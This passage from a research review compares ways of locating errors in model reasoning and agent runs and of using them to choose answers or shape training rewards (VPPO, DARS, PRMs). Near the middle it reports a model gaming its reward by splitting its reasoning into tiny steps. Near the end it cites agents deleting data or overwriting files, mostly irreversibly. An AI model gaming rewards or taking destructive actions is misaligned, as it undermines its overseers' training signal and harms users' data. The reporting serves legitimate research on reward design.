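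Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, train no reward model at all. They compare a model after reinforcement learning with the version from before it, and score an action a in situation s as

β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the later and earlier versions give to the action, and β is a constant. If training doubled an action's probability, the score is positive. For a perfectly trained model, they prove that this equals the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the model's average choice there. Real models are not perfectly trained, and Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining word scores for each task, which favors their method. They report that it approaches the step accuracy of a specially trained method on Who&When.

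### Does better localization help to choose among attempts?

Selection is the easiest use to test because the agent needs no further training. Rahman and colleagues compared Scout's choices among several finished runs with single attempts and with the choices of two frontier judges:

| Benchmark | Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Chosen by Scout (%) |
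|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

The baselines differ across benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, Kwok, Li and colleagues sampled five runs per task from Opus 4.6, so the first column is a natural baseline. The gain of 8.4 points amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, the runs came from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with about three per task. The 75.6% is Opus 4.6's score alone, so part of the 2.4-point gain may come from having other models' runs to choose from. On BixBench, Scout chose among 16 attempts per task and raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

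Scout judged only whole runs here, so its gain does not show that locating mistakes helps. The two Gemini judges' results suggest that locating mistakes and choosing among runs are separate skills. On Traverse's software runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the first mistake more than twice as often as Gemini 3 Flash, but it was worse at choosing among the SWE-bench runs. The pattern reversed on terminal tasks, where Flash was slightly better at locating mistakes and Pro was better at choosing. Kwok and colleagues also beat the single-attempt scores of frontier models by having Gemini 2.5 Flash assess whole runs.

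In mathematics, the Qwen team's comparison shows the same separation. The PRM trained on human labels was the best at locating errors but the second-worst at selecting answers, while the one trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels was the best at selecting. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that best-of-8 rewards only correct answers, so a PRM loses points when it correctly rejects a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. Several PRMs had also shifted toward judging the final answer instead of the steps. In four of them, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

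An outcome reward model, which is trained to judge only whole solutions, is an even clearer example. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, about half the 78.3 scored by the PRM of the same size. In best-of-8 selection, it scored 68.9% and the PRM scored 69.3%.

Localization and selection can still improve together. As Xie and colleagues cleaned their labels, their PRM's best-of-8 accuracy rose along with its F1:

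| PRM training | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Self-corrected continuations removed | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Labels also adjusted during training | 57.4 | 75.9 |

A single greedy answer scored 72.7% and a majority vote 75.8%. Selecting answers with the raw PRM was worse than taking the greedy answer, and nearly doubling the PRM's F1 only brought it level with voting. Across the ten PRMs compared, the rank correlation between F1 and best-of-8 accuracy is about 0.78, but the benefit of higher F1 flattens out. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are 31 points apart in F1 but only 1.1 points apart in best-of-8 accuracy.

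### Does it help in training?

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test in reinforcement learning. Its method, VPPO, uses a PRM only to find the first error in a failed solution. A correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a failed one, the part before the error gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's length-weighted average from these rewards.

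Suppose a model makes eight attempts and each failed attempt goes wrong a third of the way through. The table compares the resulting credit with a plain outcome reward, leaving out GRPO's further rescaling:

| Correct attempts | Failed attempt, outcome reward | Before the error, VPPO | From the error on, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| 1 of 8 | −0.13 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
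| 0 of 8 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.17 |

The last row matters most because when every attempt fails, the outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from, whereas VPPO still encourages the correct steps before the first error. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu, Yu and colleagues also raised any negative credit for those steps to zero.

They trained three small Qwen models and averaged accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks:

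| Model | GRPO (%) | PRM scores mixed into the reward (%) | VPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than the outcome reward. Mixing average PRM scores into the reward did worse than ignoring the steps, so a per-step signal can help or hurt depending on how training uses it.

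VPPO achieved its gains with a PRM that named the exact first error in only 63.2% of ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers. The PRM was too early in 25.0%, too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that only late answers do harm, because they reward a wrong step. Early answers do no harm compared with GRPO, which would have penalized the sound steps anyway, but they still reduce the benefit of VPPO. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.8 partly to keep late answers rare. At 0.5, the PRM was almost as accurate (61.3%) but was too late twice as often (14.6%). Two locators with the same exact accuracy can therefore differ in how useful they are for rewards. The researchers did not train with PRMs of different accuracy, so their results do not show how much a better locator would help.

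Liu, Yu and colleagues also give evidence that the sound opening of a failed attempt is worth saving. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it restarted from such an opening. The restarts had more chances to succeed, though, because the model got 32 tries from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem.

The model also learned to exploit the reward. When all the text before the first error earned credit, the model split its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the error. Giving no credit for the last part of that text largely stopped this.

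Rewarding only the steps before the first error would suit agent runs less well than mathematical arguments. Each line of a mathematical argument usually builds on all the earlier ones, but an agent's task often has independent parts, and agents can repair mistakes.

In the chair example, the first mistake is the misread date at step 2, so this rule would reward only step 1. Looking up the address at step 3 and correcting the date at step 4 would earn no reward, just like opening the old price table.

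Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, propose that an unrepaired error undermines only the work that depends on it, not everything that comes after it. In their method, DARS, a language model lists what the task requires and which requirements depend on others. The agent's progress is

Φ = (1/M) Σ Sᵢ wᵢ,

where M is the number of requirements and Sᵢ is 1 if requirement i is currently met. The weight wᵢ is 1 unless something that requirement i depends on is broken. In that case it is e^(−λd), where d is the number of links to the nearest broken requirement and λ sets how fast credit fades. Each step earns the change in Φ.

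Suppose λ = 1 and the quote requires a date, an address, a unit price and a multiplication that depends on the price. Steps 3 and 4 each earn 0.25. Opening the old table earns 0, while opening the current one would have earned 0.25. The multiplication earns 0.09 because it uses the wrong price. Opening the old table gets no explicit penalty, but the agent learns to avoid it by comparison with attempts that earned more.

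DARS improved success in simulated household tasks by up to 10 points over GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same situation. Replacing the dependencies between requirements with a chain, in which each depends on the one before, lowered performance. This suggests that the structure of the task matters as well as the position of the error. DARS relies on a language model to identify what each step broke or repaired, so it needs more information than the location of one mistake.

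### Are outcome rewards enough?

Outcome rewards can separate good steps from bad ones without a judge, given enough attempts. In the chair example, the agents succeed every time after opening the current price table and 20% of the time after opening the old one. Runs that open the old table fail far more often, so training makes that step less likely. Training adds no extra penalty for misreading the date, because the chance of success is 80% with or without that mistake. A single run's outcome is weak evidence about any one step, but the noise averages out over many runs, and no judge's habits can bias the result.

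The selection results also favor outcome-based scoring, since an outcome model chose almost as well as the best PRM. The training results favor it too, since mixed PRM scores failed and the outcome-only reward performed best for all three models.

Outcome rewards are weakest on tasks that the model almost never solves. Liu, Yu and colleagues prove this for an idealized tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths. For a tree with H steps, the number of attempts needed grows at least like 2ᴴ/H with an outcome reward, but at most like H with their per-step reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. At 20 steps, these expressions equal roughly 52,000 and 20. Real models are already more likely to generate sensible steps when training starts, so the practical difference is smaller, as the paper's gains of under two points suggest.

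Another objection is that outcome rewards reinforce every step of a successful run, including wrong ones. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step. Monte Carlo labels have the same weakness because they also depend on the final answer. A PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found, on average, only 3.8% of the errors in flawed ProcessBench solutions with correct answers. One trained on human labels found 38.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found 53.9%.

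Agents have the same problem. In Rahman and colleagues' collection, 44% of the solved software runs and 23% of the solved terminal runs contained a labeled mistake. Many of these mistakes were harmless because the agent recovered, but others were not. In a safety audit, a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files, and classified 75% of them as irreversible. An outcome reward would encourage such an action whenever the task still passed. Human annotators had labeled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, so a reward based on their labels would also fail to penalize many of them.
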